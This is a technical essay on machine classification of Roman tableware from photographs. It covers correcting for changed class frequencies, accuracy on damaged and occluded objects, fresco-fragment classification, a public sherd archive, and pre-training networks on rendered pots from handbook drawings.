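FMAPLS estimated the class frequencies best on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, EM had slightly higher accuracy even though its estimate had twice the error, so accuracy again depended only loosely on the quality of the estimate. EM's poor result on ImageNet-LT may come from badly calibrated probabilities.

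BBSE became erratic when the training classes were very uneven. In the most uneven CIFAR-100 setting, where the most common training class had about 50 times as many images as the rarest, its KL divergence varied between 0.65 and 2.26 across test mixes. Its accuracy was as low as 45%, compared with 53% for EM on the same mix. This fits the theory, since σ cannot exceed the share of the rarest class.

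Hu and Barria report no accuracy for uncorrected networks, so we cannot tell from their tables whether any of these corrections helped. The version that handles one image at a time needed about 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle on CIFAR-100 and about 10,000 on ImageNet-LT, and few museums will receive that many new pots at once.

### When to leave the classifier uncorrected

An unnecessary correction can lower accuracy. When Saerens and colleagues applied EM to artificial data whose class frequencies had not changed, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9%. The loss was tiny, but the test set had a thousand cases and only two classes. With nine classes and a few dozen pots, the estimated ratios would be much noisier.

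They therefore recommend testing for a change in class frequencies before correcting for one. For each new image, the test multiplies each class's posterior by its estimated ratio q(y)/p(y), adds up the products and takes the logarithm of the sum. If the frequencies have not changed, twice the total of these logarithms over all images approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k classes. With nine classes, a value above 15.5 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. In the example with four photographs, the result is 0.7, below the threshold of 3.84 for two classes, so the fall from 50 to 22% is no evidence of a real change. On the artificial data, the test detected all eight shifted mixtures in each of the ten runs and gave no false positives.

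The test assumes that the images are independent. It would count thirty photographs of one pot as thirty separate pieces of evidence for the same form, and would detect a shift almost every time. Using one photograph per pot, or averaging the posteriors for each pot first, avoids this problem.

A significant result shows that something has changed, but not that the new frequencies are well estimated. Lipton and colleagues point out that other kinds of shift can also change the mix of predicted labels. If the validation set has only two or three objects per class, the uncorrected classifier is usually the safer choice, particularly if its lowest recall is acceptable. After the best pre-training, the pottery network would get at least about 72% right for any mix of the nine forms, as long as the pots looked like those in the museum. A correction based on a bad estimate changes the recalls,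 so it would not guarantee that minimum.

Known class frequencies can also be misleading. The museum's own counts would suit a classifier used to relabel its collection, but Núñez Jareño and colleagues explain that these counts reflect how popular each form was, how well it survived, and what excavators and curators chose to keep. Adjusting a classifier to match them for a new excavation could replace one wrong prior with another.

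It may be simplest to estimate the class frequencies by having a specialist identify a random sample of the new pots. With 50 pots, the standard error for a class with a true share of 20% is about 6 percentage points, roughly a third of the error that two validation pots could cause in the two-class example. This estimate doesn't depend on the classifier, its calibration or the assumption that only the frequencies have changed. The museum can also use the same pots to test whether the correction improves accuracy on its own material.

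## Damaged and incomplete objects

A photograph of a broken pot may lack the part that distinguishes its class from a similar one. It also shows features that intact pots don't have, such as a jagged edge, a strip of rough clay or a gap that exposes the inner wall. The outline changes too, which is a problem when two classes differ mainly in their proportions.

Suppose a dish is 18 cm wide and 4 cm high, so its height is 22% of its width. If a break removes a third of the visible width, that figure rises to 33%, and the dish looks more like a small bowl. The break also affects cropping, because the program that Núñez Jareño and colleagues used cuts out a square whose side is 1.5 times the pot's longer dimension. For this dish, the square shrinks from 27 to 18 cm. Scaling it to the standard image size then makes the surviving part appear 50% larger, so even the undamaged areas look different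 from the training images.

A network trained on enough broken objects can learn to ignore broken edges and cope with altered outlines. More training can't make up for a missing diagnostic part, although a photograph from another side may show the same feature intact. The best remedy therefore depends on which of these effects causes most of the errors.

### Accuracy on broken pots

Almost all the pots in the museum study had some damage, but only about 31 of the 108 test pots in each partition had the label "damaged" (half or more of the circumference in poor condition). Almost half of these belonged to one class, Dr18. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3, with the number of damaged test pots averaged over the 20 partitions.

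| Class | Damaged test pots | ImageNet only: undamaged | ImageNet only: damaged | Best synthetic: undamaged | Best synthetic: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr18 | 13.60 | 70% | 48% | 90% | 60% |
| Dr24–25 | 0.20 | 86% | 31% | 89% | 36% |
| Dr27 | 4.75 | 80% | 53% | 92% | 69% |
| Dr29 | 5.55 | 79% | 69% | 88% | 72% |
| Dr33 | 1.95 | 92% | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| Dr35 | 0 | 67% | – | 80% | – |
| Dr36 | 3.05 | 64% | 53% | 77% | 63% |
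| Dr37 | 0.40 | 64% | 56% | 82% | 76% |
| Dr38 | 1.05 | 75% | 79% | 82% | 78% |

The figures for Dr24–25 and Dr37 mean very little. The counts suggest that each class has just one damaged pot, which was in the test set of four partitions for Dr24–25 and eight for Dr37. The large drop for Dr24–25 therefore probably comes from a single pot.

The study gives no overall accuracy for damaged pots, but one can calculate it from these figures. To make sure that the comparison involves the same mix of classes, both accuracies need the same weights. With d(y) for the number of damaged test pots in class y, the robustness gap is

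Σ d(y) [undamaged accuracy(y) − damaged accuracy(y)] / Σ d(y).

With ImageNet weights, accuracy was about 74% on undamaged pots and 56% on damaged ones, a gap of about 18 points. The best synthetic pre-training raised these accuracies to about 89% and 67%, but widened the gap to about 22 points. Pre-training on the two other sets of synthetic pots also widened the gap, to about 22 and 24 points.

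Núñez Jareño and colleagues write that pre-training seems to help mitigate the fall in accuracy for damaged pots. With pre-training, the network classified 10% more photographs of these pots correctly. But pre-training helped more with undamaged pots, even though the researchers had used an algorithm to break the simulated pots. It removed more than half of the errors on undamaged pots and about a quarter of those on damaged ones.

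It is less certain that the gap widened than that it exists. Most of the widening comes from Dr18, where the difference between undamaged and damaged pots grew from 22 to 30 points. Without that class, the gap would have grown only from 14.7 to 15.6 points. Dr18 combines several related forms and their decorated variants, so its damaged pots may also differ from the undamaged ones in form. It is safer to conclude that pre-training raised accuracy on both groups without narrowing the gap between them.

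The gap may reflect differences between pots other than damage, since nobody photographed the same pot before and after it broke. It may also understate the effect of visible damage, because a pot with half its circumference in poor condition can look nearly intact from its better side.

The team drew the training pots at random, so about nine of the 36 in each partition were probably damaged. With ImageNet weights, the gap tends to be smaller in classes where damage is more common. There is no gap for Dr38, where about half the pots are damaged, and a gap of 27 points for Dr27, where about a fifth are. Training on broken pots may therefore help. But a network could also have learned that a broken pot is more likely to be a Dr38 than a Dr35, which would raise accuracy on damaged Dr38 pots without improving how well the network recognizes their form. There are too few classes to decide between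 these explanations.

### Hidden parts and missing parts

Researchers have studied occlusion, in which another object hides part of the target, far more than breakage. Occlusion is easy to simulate by pasting a box over a photograph. Moving the camera may reveal a hidden part, but not one that has broken off. Both occlusion and breakage leave the network with fewer visible parts, but an occluder also adds its own colours and textures, while a missing piece exposes the background or the inside of the object. Findings about the loss of parts should therefore carry over to damage better than findings about the effects of the occluder.

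Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separated these two effects. They covered up to 90% of the image in photographs of 196 car models with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble, and tested a DINOv2 vision transformer fine-tuned on unobstructed cars. Vegetation and rubble lowered its accuracy much more than grey patches did, and smoke had an intermediate effect. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer showed that it still relied on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but often relied on the occluder when the cover was vegetation or rubble. Since the hidden area could be the same in each case, the extra errors came from distraction by the occluder.

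A well-known result for vision transformers probably reflects distraction as well. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet pictures into 196 square patches and blacked out some of them. With half of each picture missing, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size, got 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. The remaining patches contained enough information for DeiT-S, so the loss of parts can't explain the CNN's failure.

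The black squares change a CNN's features throughout the image. When Naseer and colleagues removed a quarter of the patches, the correlation between ResNet-50's final features before and after was 0.32, compared with 0.90 for the transformer DeiT-B. One likely reason is that the squares create sharp edges, which a CNN's filters respond to. The test also suited the transformers unusually well because the black squares, unlike a crack in a pot, matched the size and position of the patches that the transformers process. Each patch was therefore either complete or entirely black, and attention could give the black ones little weight.

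The colour of whatever covers an object also affects recognition. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed bars across 80 ImageNet pictures. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. The study tested 165 people, who briefly saw a covered picture, then an uncovered one, and had to say whether both showed the same kind of object. Their accuracy was 93.0% without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Older CNN designs showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest accuracy on black bars and the highest on scene-coloured ones. Most of the transformers followed the human pattern, although the differences were small.

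A missing piece of a pot usually exposes the cloth behind it, so it resembles a scene-coloured bar more than a black one. Tests with black boxes may therefore exaggerate how badly a CNN would do on broken pots. This inference is based on 80 pictures of other objects, and King and colleagues did not test damage.

### How networks and people cope with real occlusion

The difference between CNNs and transformers is much smaller when real objects hide part of the target. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, cut 88,000 pictures out of videos, showing objects in 23 classes, mostly animals. They kept the training and test objects separate and fine-tuned the networks only on fully visible objects. They asked 20 people to label some of the test pictures and excluded the two who did worst compared with others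 who labeled the same pictures.

| | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Total loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% | 17.4 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 11.9 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 6.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 (CNN) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 17.9 |
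| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 20.1 |
| CompositionalNet (part-based) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 23.9 |

Swin-B was the most accurate network at every level, but it lost as many points as ResNet-50. Kassaw and colleagues found that all networks lost accuracy at about the same rate on their larger test set, so the best network for visible objects was usually also the best for hidden ones. The results in the table are based on only 184 pictures per level, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

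People lost almost 15 points, nearly as many as Swin-B. In the experiments on unusual poses, by contrast, people with unlimited time recognised rotated objects about as well as upright ones. Hiding half of an object evidently removes information that even a person needs, although the pictures at each level show different objects and some may be harder to recognise. As with the overhead views, a test with archaeologists would show how much of the loss on damaged pots a better network could recover.

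The transformers' advantage may come partly from their training. Naseer and colleagues note that transformers are usually trained with heavy augmentation, and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) reports that their relative robustness can depend strongly on the exact architecture and training recipe. The shape of the hidden area also matters. Kassaw and colleagues found that CNNs did particularly badly with diffuse occlusion, such as an animal behind a fence or leaves. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports the same for grids and rain. It attributes this to CNNs combining distant regions only in their deeper layers, after the affected features have already been mixed with the useful ones. If this carries over to damage, a pot with many small chips could be harder for a CNN than one with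 a single large piece missing.

Part-based models seem well suited to broken objects because they can recognise a pot's foot even when the rim is missing. CompositionalNet groups a CNN's features into typical parts and separates those that belong to the object from those that belong to an occluder. It outperformed ordinary CNNs in earlier tests on vehicles but was the worst model in this comparison. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that their more varied classes and scenes were too complex for it. Classifying nine types of pot against a plain cloth is a much simpler problem, so this result doesn't rule out the approach for pottery, but there is no strong reason to expect it to beat a newer general-purpose network.

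The same researchers also compared real occlusion with artificial damage (boxes, noise and pasted objects). The networks ranked in a similar order under all of them. Artificial damage might therefore be good enough for choosing between networks, even if it gives a wrong estimate of how much performance they lose.

### Training with parts erased

General-purpose augmentation does not seem to be enough to prepare a network for missing parts, although hiding random parts of the training images is the obvious approach. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, Mixup, which averages two images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, had small and inconsistent effects. Swin-B still lost 17.4 points with CutMix.

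Erasing parts of the training pictures works better when the erased areas resemble the damage expected in use. King and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on tiny ImageNet pictures and tested it on pictures that each had a square patch in one of the picture's own main colours. Accuracy was 61.6% without erasing, 62.3% after training with black squares and 65.7% after training with squares in the picture's own colours. On complete pictures, both kinds of erasing raised accuracy by about one point. A small vision transformer gained 2.3 points on the patched pictures from coloured squares and nothing from black ones. The coloured squares had an advantage in this comparison because the test patches were of the same kind.

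The amount of erasing matters as well. Gijzen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each of eleven maximum levels of occlusion, from 0 to 100%. Each did best on test images with about as much occlusion as the maximum in its training. They used this finding in a method with four steps:

1. The program compares every patch of the test image with patches from unobstructed reference photographs, of which one per class was enough. Patches without a close match get a high anomaly score.
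2. It paints the regions with high scores grey, which removes the distracting texture.
3. The average score over the whole image serves as an estimate of how much of the image is hidden.
4. The network trained for that level classifies the image.

The method raised the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion level by 18.5 points compared with a network trained on images with vegetation, and by 23.7 points compared with one trained only on complete images. It was also better than any single network trained with grey patches.

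The detection step is the hardest to transfer to broken objects. Rough clay along a break might get a high anomaly score, and painting it grey could help. But where a piece is missing, the photograph shows blue cloth, which is also in the reference photographs, so the program would not flag the gap and would underestimate the damage. Detection also became unreliable in the original tests when most of the car was hidden. The chance that a hidden pixel had a higher anomaly score than a visible one was about 95% when a fifth of the image was hidden, but only 58 to 76% when four fifths was hidden.

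Random erasing in training avoids this problem and needs no extra objects, so it is a sensible choice for a small dataset. For pots, the patches should match the colour of the cloth and go onto the photograph before the cropping program runs, so that the network also trains on the changes of outline and scale that a real break causes. However, random patches will often miss the diagnostic part. *CODI* (2026), which introduces a way of training vision transformers without labels, includes a more demanding test that removes the patches with the most attention. The CODI networks kept a clear advantage over the comparison networks in this test, which suggests that they depended less on a few patches. A pottery study could do something similar by covering the rim in every test photograph.

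### Cropped wings and fragments of wall paintings

Few studies deal with objects that are actually incomplete. In *Wing Interferential Patterns (WIPs) and machine learning*, Cannet, Simon-Chane and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to identify tsetse flies from the coloured patterns that light produces on their wings. They had 1,766 pictures from 23 species and subspecies. On unaltered pictures, accuracy was between 90 and 100% for three groups of closely related flies. For individual species and subspecies, it was mostly between 33 and 100%, but it was 0% for two classes with only two test pictures each.

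To imitate damage during trapping, they cropped the outer part, the inner part or the trailing edge of the wing. One advantage over the pottery comparison is that the cropped and complete pictures show the same wing. However, they report only whether the network identified all, some or none of the altered pictures of each species, and some of these pictures came from the training set. Blurring had little effect on most specimens, but they conclude that altering the pictures generally made recognition worse. The study shows how to set up a paired test of missing parts, but it can't provide a reliable figure for the loss in accuracy.

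There are better numbers for fragments of paintings. Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues (2026), in *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification*, tried to recognise the style of a wall painting from a single piece. A standard vision transformer places each piece on a square canvas and processes the empty surroundings along with the paint. They tested two changes to this:

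- Masking prevents the network from using empty patches. If lᵢ is 1 for a patch that contains some of the fragment and 0 for an empty one, patches i and j can exchange information only if lᵢlⱼ = 1.
- Inpainting uses another program to fill the surroundings with invented paint, so that the fragment becomes a complete square.

On CLEOPATRA, a dataset with 11 styles, the standard network classified 60.4% of fragments correctly. Masking raised this to 61.6% and inpainting to 62.3%. Adding a contrastive loss, which makes the predicted probabilities of fragments in the same style more alike, raised accuracy by about another point. A weighted combination of all three networks reached 65.6%. These gains are modest and come from single training runs. The 5,713 test fragments come from only eight paintings, so a different choice of paintings could easily change the figures by more than five points.

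A second dataset, POMPAAF, shows the effect of the size and shape of the pieces. It contains 311 Pompeian paintings in four styles, which were cut up by software in several ways. The figures are for the combined network.

| Cut | Larger pieces | Smaller pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, 12 or 160 per painting | 71.4% | 63.8% |
| Irregular pieces with eroded edges, 12 or 160 per painting | 69.4% | 60.0% |
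| Pieces between crossing lines, 5 or 20 cuts | 62.4% | 51.6% |

Smaller pieces lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Irregular, eroded edges lowered it by only 2 to 4 points compared with squares. Cutting along crossing lines produced about as many pieces as the other methods but much lower accuracy, probably because some of those pieces are thin slivers with little paint on them. Because all these networks were trained on the kind of piece they were tested on, the results suggest that a network can adapt to irregular edges and that most of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from lost content.

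Miketek and colleagues also examined which parts of the picture the networks relied on. Reducing a fragment to its silhouette or replacing its interior with one average colour made the predictions much worse. About 10% of the evidence for an answer came from outside the fragment in the standard and masked networks, compared with 28% in the inpainted network, where another program had generated that part of the picture. This is a serious drawback for heritage work, even though inpainting produced the best single network.

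A more trustworthy way to fill a gap in a side view of a wheel-made pot would be to use software to mirror the surviving half. This wouldn't work if the same part were missing on both sides, and it would still need testing.

Results on painted fragments are probably too optimistic for plain pots. Brushwork and colour occur all over a painting, so a small piece can still contain them, but a piece from the middle of a pot's wall may contain nothing that identifies its form. Results on decorated pottery are probably too optimistic for the same reason. The review *Machine learning applications in archaeological practices* (2025) reports that archaeologists use machine learning to classify ceramics more often than any other type of artefact. In one of the best-known projects, researchers at Northern Arizona University fine-tuned two CNNs on 3,064 photographs of painted sherds, or broken pieces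 of pots, to predict their period (*sorting shattered traditions*). The Past's *Using computer science to classify potsherds* reports that the system was as accurate as human specialists, and in some cases more accurate. However, these sherds had painted designs, which many Roman tableware forms lack.

### A public archive of Roman sherds

The pottery study belonged to a larger project, Arch-I-Scan, which released its data in 2026. *The Arch-I-Scan Project, 2019-2023* (Allison and van Helden, 2026) describes 197,260 photographs of 28,158 sherds, mostly of the same red tableware, from four archaeological collections in Britain. Each sherd usually has seven photographs, including one of the clay at high magnification. The archive also contains 64 three-dimensional models of pottery forms and 13,504 photographs of the 384 nearly complete vessels from the museum, with file names that identify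 the damaged vessels.

Compared with the 2021 study, the sherd collection has about 37 times as many photographs but 174 times as many objects. For the common forms at least, it is no longer a small dataset. This makes it possible to test several things that 45 or so damaged pots could not settle:

- Researchers can train a network on nearly complete vessels and test it on sherds of the same forms. This would measure the robustness gap for extreme damage, with hundreds or thousands of test objects.
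- They can add sherds to the training set in growing numbers and see how far the gap closes. If it stops closing while accuracy is still low, the missing parts are probably to blame.
- They can leave out one of the four collections and test on it, which shows whether a network trained on broken pieces from some places works on those from another.

Each sherd in the archive has its own folder, so the data is easy to split by object, but two sherds may come from the same pot. Keeping all sherds from the same excavation context on the same side of the split is safer, and the file names usually identify the context. The magnified photographs show the clay rather than the shape, so a test of form recognition should leave them out or report their results separately.

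Allison and van Helden kept a separate folder for sherds that specialists could not securely assign to a form. Accuracy on the labelled sherds will therefore overstate accuracy on all excavated sherds. Running the network on the unassigned sherds would at least show whether it gives them low probabilities, as a well-calibrated classifier should.

The three-dimensional models allow a more controlled experiment because software can render the same pot with and without damage. One version could have a piece missing, a second could be complete but have the rough line of a break across its surface, and a third could have the piece missing from the first version hidden behind a plain patch that keeps the pot's outline and scale unchanged. The drop in accuracy on the second version would measure the effect of new edges alone. Comparing accuracy on the first and third would show how much the altered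 outline adds to the effect of losing the piece.

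## Pre-training on synthetic images

Rendered pots can also serve as training images. Núñez Jareño and colleagues had only four real pots of each class to train on, and the Covid pandemic made it harder to photograph more, as van Helden (2022) explains in *The Arch-I-Scan Project*. But archaeologists had already published profile drawings of the standard forms in handbooks. The team turned these drawings into thousands of simulated pots and trained the networks first on pictures of them, then on real photographs.

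### From a handbook drawing to a broken pot

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Scan the profile drawings. The team used Peter Webster's *Roman Samian Pottery in Britain* (1996) and erased by hand every detail that does not run all the way around the pot. Each drawing became a grid of pixels, with the value 1 for black and 0 for white.
2. Extract the outline. The program compares each pixel's value with those of two neighbours, one in the previous row and one in the previous column, and adds up the two absolute differences. If the sum is greater than 0, the pixel belongs to the outline. Comparing in one direction only would miss the stretches of outline that run in that direction. The program then sorts these pixels into a list that follows the outline.
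3. Rotate the outline around the pot's axis. A point at distance r from the axis and height h becomes a ring of points (r cos a, r sin a, h), where a runs from 0 to 360 degrees. The rings together form a mesh, a surface made of connected points.
4. Break the mesh at random places.
5. Render it from varied angles and under varied light. For each set, the team threw out pictures taken from too close and pictures with defects from the breaking.
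6. Pre-train a network on these pictures. It starts from ImageNet weights, with a new final layer for the nine pottery classes.
7. Fine-tune it on the real photographs of the four training pots per class.

The team kept the last two steps separate because mixing the two kinds of image would have meant training on about ten synthetic images for every real one. The networks without synthetic pre-training skipped step 6, so every comparison below is between networks pre-trained on ImageNet alone and networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then on synthetic pots.

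For each break, the program picks a centre P near the surface, a radius R, and n random points p₁ to pₙ at distances between r_min and r_max from P. It removes a mesh point x if

|x − P| < R and |x − P| < |x − pₖ| for every k.

The first condition alone would remove a smooth, round piece from every pot. The second adds a flat cut halfway between P and each random point, and the mesh beyond the cut stays. If R is 4 cm and one random point lies 5 cm to the right of P, the cut is 2.5 cm to the right of P. A mesh point 3 cm to the right of P is only 2 cm from the random point, so it stays even though it is inside the sphere. A mesh point 3 cm to the left of P is removed, unless another random point is closer to it than P is. Random points more than 2R from P have no effect, because their cuts fall outside the sphere. With several random points, the hole has an irregular shape with corners.

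The rule is easy to program and gives endless variety, but it does not account for the material. A real pot is more likely to break where its wall is thin or already cracked.

*Computational Ceramicology* (2019) describes an earlier system that makes artificial outlines of sherds directly from catalogue drawings, without 3D models. Outlines have no colour or shadow to simulate, which leaves less room for error, but someone has to obtain the outline of each real sherd before the system can classify it.

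### Three sets of simulated pots

To find out how realistic the pictures need to be, Núñez Jareño and colleagues made three sets. They produced the first with Matplotlib, a Python package for drawing charts, and the other two with Blender, a 3D modelling program.

| | Matplotlib | Blender1 | Blender2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Setting | Pot floats on a plain background | Copy of the museum's photography corner | Same as Blender1 |
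| Light | One distant lamp at varying angles, no cast shadows | Several kinds of lamp, with cast shadows | Same as Blender1 |
| Surface | Plain, with slight random bumps | Default material in the colour of the pots | Closer to the real ware, sometimes shiny |
| Decoration | None | None | On half the images of five classes |

The decoration in Blender2 consists of stripes near the top of Dr24–25, four or six leaves on the rims of Dr35 and Dr36, and random relief on Dr29 and Dr37.

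Every image shows a different simulated pot, so each class has at least 1,000 pots instead of four. These pots vary much less than 1,000 real ones would. Their shapes come from a small number of drawings per class, whereas real potters made some bowls a little deeper or wider than others. Most of the variety in the simulated pots is in the breaks, the light, the camera angle and the surface.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

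The table shows average accuracy on real photographs over the 20 partitions, with all classes weighted equally. The number in brackets is the standard deviation between partitions, in points.

| Network | ImageNet only | Matplotlib | Blender1 | Blender2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 71.9% (4.7) | 77.1% (3.3) | 80.9% (2.5) | 81.8% (2.1) |
| ResNet50 v2 | 66.7% (4.7) | 72.6% (3.4) | 76.5% (3.0) | 77.9% (2.3) |
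| MobileNet v2 | 65.5% (4.9) | 70.5% (3.9) | 75.2% (2.8) | 76.9% (3.2) |
| VGG19 | 55.2% (5.7) | 67.1% (3.9) | 72.7% (2.4) | 73.5% (2.5) |

All three synthetic sets improved all four networks. With Blender2, the gain ranged from about 10 points for Inception v3 to 18 for VGG19, which also started with the most errors. The networks differ less in the share of errors removed, which was 41% for VGG19 and about a third for each of the others.

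Even the crude Matplotlib pictures provided between 44 and 65% of the full gain, and Blender1 provided at least 85%. The more realistic surfaces and decoration of Blender2 added only 0.8 to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error for each network. Blender2 did better than Blender1 with all four networks, but they classified the same pots, so this is weaker evidence than results from four separate collections would be.

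Synthetic pre-training also made the results more consistent. Inception v3 with Blender2 got 78% on its worst partition, better than its average of 72% with ImageNet weights alone. Its spread fell from 4.7 to 2.1 points. Higher accuracy alone would have reduced the spread only to about 4.0 points, because the standard deviation of a share p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The networks evidently depended less on which four pots they got.

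Inception v3 confused some classes much less often after pre-training on Blender2. It mistook 11% of Dr35 photographs for Dr27 with ImageNet weights and 4% with Blender2, and the share of Dr18 photographs it mistook for Dr36 fell from 14% to 7%. Its confusion between Dr35 and Dr36, which have nearly the same shape, hardly changed, at 10 to 12% in both directions.

### The reality gap

A network trained only on simulated images usually does worse on real images than the same network trained on real ones. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. When Núñez Jareño and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, Inception v3 classified 20% of real photographs correctly after training on Matplotlib images, 35% after Blender1 and 33% after Blender2, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on photographs of real pots gave 72%, so the gap was between 37 and 52 percentage points.

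A simplified example shows how a network with 33% accuracy can be a better starting point than ImageNet weights. Suppose a network reduces each picture to one score and classifies it as a cup if the score is below 2 and as a bowl if it is above 2. Simulated cups score about 1 and simulated bowls about 3, so the network classifies them all correctly. Real photographs are darker, and suppose this adds 2 to every score. Real cups then score about 3 and real bowls about 5, so the network classifies everything as a bowl and is no more accurate than guessing. But the score still separates the two forms perfectly, and a few real pots are enough to move the threshold to 4. Finding such a score in the first place would be much harder with only four pots per class.

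The results for single classes fit this explanation. Without fine-tuning, the networks usually did well on Dr38 and badly on Dr18. After fine-tuning, Dr18 gained 18 points from the Blender2 pre-training and Dr38 only 3. Accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much a class will benefit. High recall for one class can mean that the network gives that label too often, as with the bowls in the example.

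One could test the explanation directly by freezing the network after synthetic pre-training and training only its final layer on the real pots. If accuracy rose to near 80%, the network must have had the useful features before it was trained on the real pots.

The same two stages work on a much larger scale. *SAM 3D* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct an object's 3D shape from a single photograph, first on synthetic scenes and then on natural images. The paper reports that what the network learns from synthetic scenes carries over to natural images, given enough training in the second stage.

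### Which part of the simulation helped

The synthetic sets gave the networks more pots, more camera angles, simulated breaks and the specialists' knowledge of what each form should look like. Núñez Jareño and colleagues did not remove these one at a time, so their results only hint at how much each contributed.

What the networks learned from the synthetic images seems to have helped with pots in general. The gain was about equal for all views, although overhead and upside-down photographs should have gained the most if the extra angles were the main benefit. Nor did the gap between undamaged and damaged pots narrow, as we would expect if the benefit came mainly from the simulated breaks.

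Decoration had no clear effect either. For undamaged pots, Inception v3 was on average 1.2 points more accurate after pre-training on Blender2 than on Blender1 in the five classes with added decoration, and 1.5 points more accurate in the other four. The improvement from Matplotlib to Blender1 is much larger, but it can't be attributed to a single change because the two sets differ in background, shadows, lamps and number of images.

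The handbook's value is the hardest to judge, because all three sets use its drawings. A control experiment could pre-train a network on the same number of rendered pots with invented profiles, sorted into nine made-up classes. If this helped just as much after fine-tuning, the networks would mainly be benefiting from practice at telling wheel-made pots apart. If it helped less, the difference would show how much the drawings contribute. Further runs could leave out the breaks or fix the camera at one angle.

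Other researchers could do much of this without access to the pots' makers or a new simulator. Núñez Jareño and colleagues put the three image sets and some of the trained networks in their *Arch-I-Scan data repository* (2021), but the museum must authorise access to the real photographs. The 3D models in Allison and van Helden's archive also come from Webster's drawings, and the project used them to simulate both sherds and vessels.

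### Domain randomisation

Núñez Jareño and colleagues tried to reduce the reality gap with domain randomisation. Instead of imitating one real setting as closely as possible, this method varies the simulation so widely that a real photograph looks like just another variation. Write s for the settings of the simulator, such as light, colour and camera angle, and y for the class. Training looks for the weights W that minimise the average of

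L(W; image(y, s), y)

over random draws of y and s, where L is the cross-entropy. If the program draws s in the same way for every class, a shadow or a tint says nothing about the class, and the network has to rely on what remains, mainly the shape.

The number of images matters less than what varies between them. According to the review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), extra renders may not reduce the gap between synthetic and real images if they repeat the same assumptions about lighting, materials and backgrounds.

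Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, made the kind of step-by-step comparison that the pottery study lacks. They trained a detector to find and name 32 small industrial parts, such as screws, washers and springs, in pictures. They used 3,200 synthetic images and no real ones for training, then tested the detector on 508 real photographs. Its score, mean average precision, is higher when it finds more parts and gives fewer false answers. An answer counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, and a perfect detector scores 100.

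| Source of the 3D shape | Surface | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Design file | Realistic, made by hand | 92.5 |
| Design file | Generated by AI from one photograph | 85.9 |
| Reconstruction from many photographs | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Reconstruction from many photographs | As photographed | 86.6 |
| TRELLIS, the 3D generator | Generated by TRELLIS | 86.8 |

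Random materials worked better than carefully made realistic ones, and they raised the score for the reconstructed parts by six points. Araya-Martinez and colleagues explain that the reconstructed surfaces include shadows and highlights from the original photographs, which the detector learns as if they belonged to the part.

Some properties of the synthetic images should be realistic rather than random. The largest improvement came from simulating gravity, so that parts came to rest as they would on a real table. Using the settings of the real camera also helped. Randomising a feature that distinguishes two classes would do harm, because the network could no longer use it. Several of the parts come in two sizes, so the team kept the simulated camera at realistic distances to keep size visible. On photographs of a single such part, the detector named 41 of 51 correctly, compared with about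 half if it had guessed the size. Rendering can't restore the size information that cropping removed in the pottery study, but a future study could keep it by photographing all pots from a fixed distance and cropping every picture equally.

The choice of surface hardly mattered once the training set included a few real photographs. Adding five raised the scores from 95.1 to 98.5 with random materials and from 92.5 to 98.3 with realistic ones. Similarly, Blender1 and Blender2 were nearly equal on the pottery after fine-tuning. But a single photograph of the industrial parts can contain two of every kind, so five photographs may show hundreds of objects. The parts are also mass-produced, so a design file describes each one almost exactly, whereas real pots vary around the typical shape drawn in a handbook.

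Anyone who tries this should also keep some real objects for validation. Both detectors scored 99.3 on synthetic validation images, which gave no sign that one would do better than the other on real photographs.

### Training images from generative models

Text-to-image models can produce training pictures without any 3D model. The best-known success used a large dataset, ImageNet. Azizi and colleagues adapted a text-to-image model to it and generated images for every class, according to *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026). A ResNet-50 classified 76.8% of the test images correctly when trained on real images, 65.0% when trained only on generated images, and 79.3% when trained on both.

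Progress in image generation has not made unadapted models better at this. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025. With each, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the result. Five of the models show the pattern:

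| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
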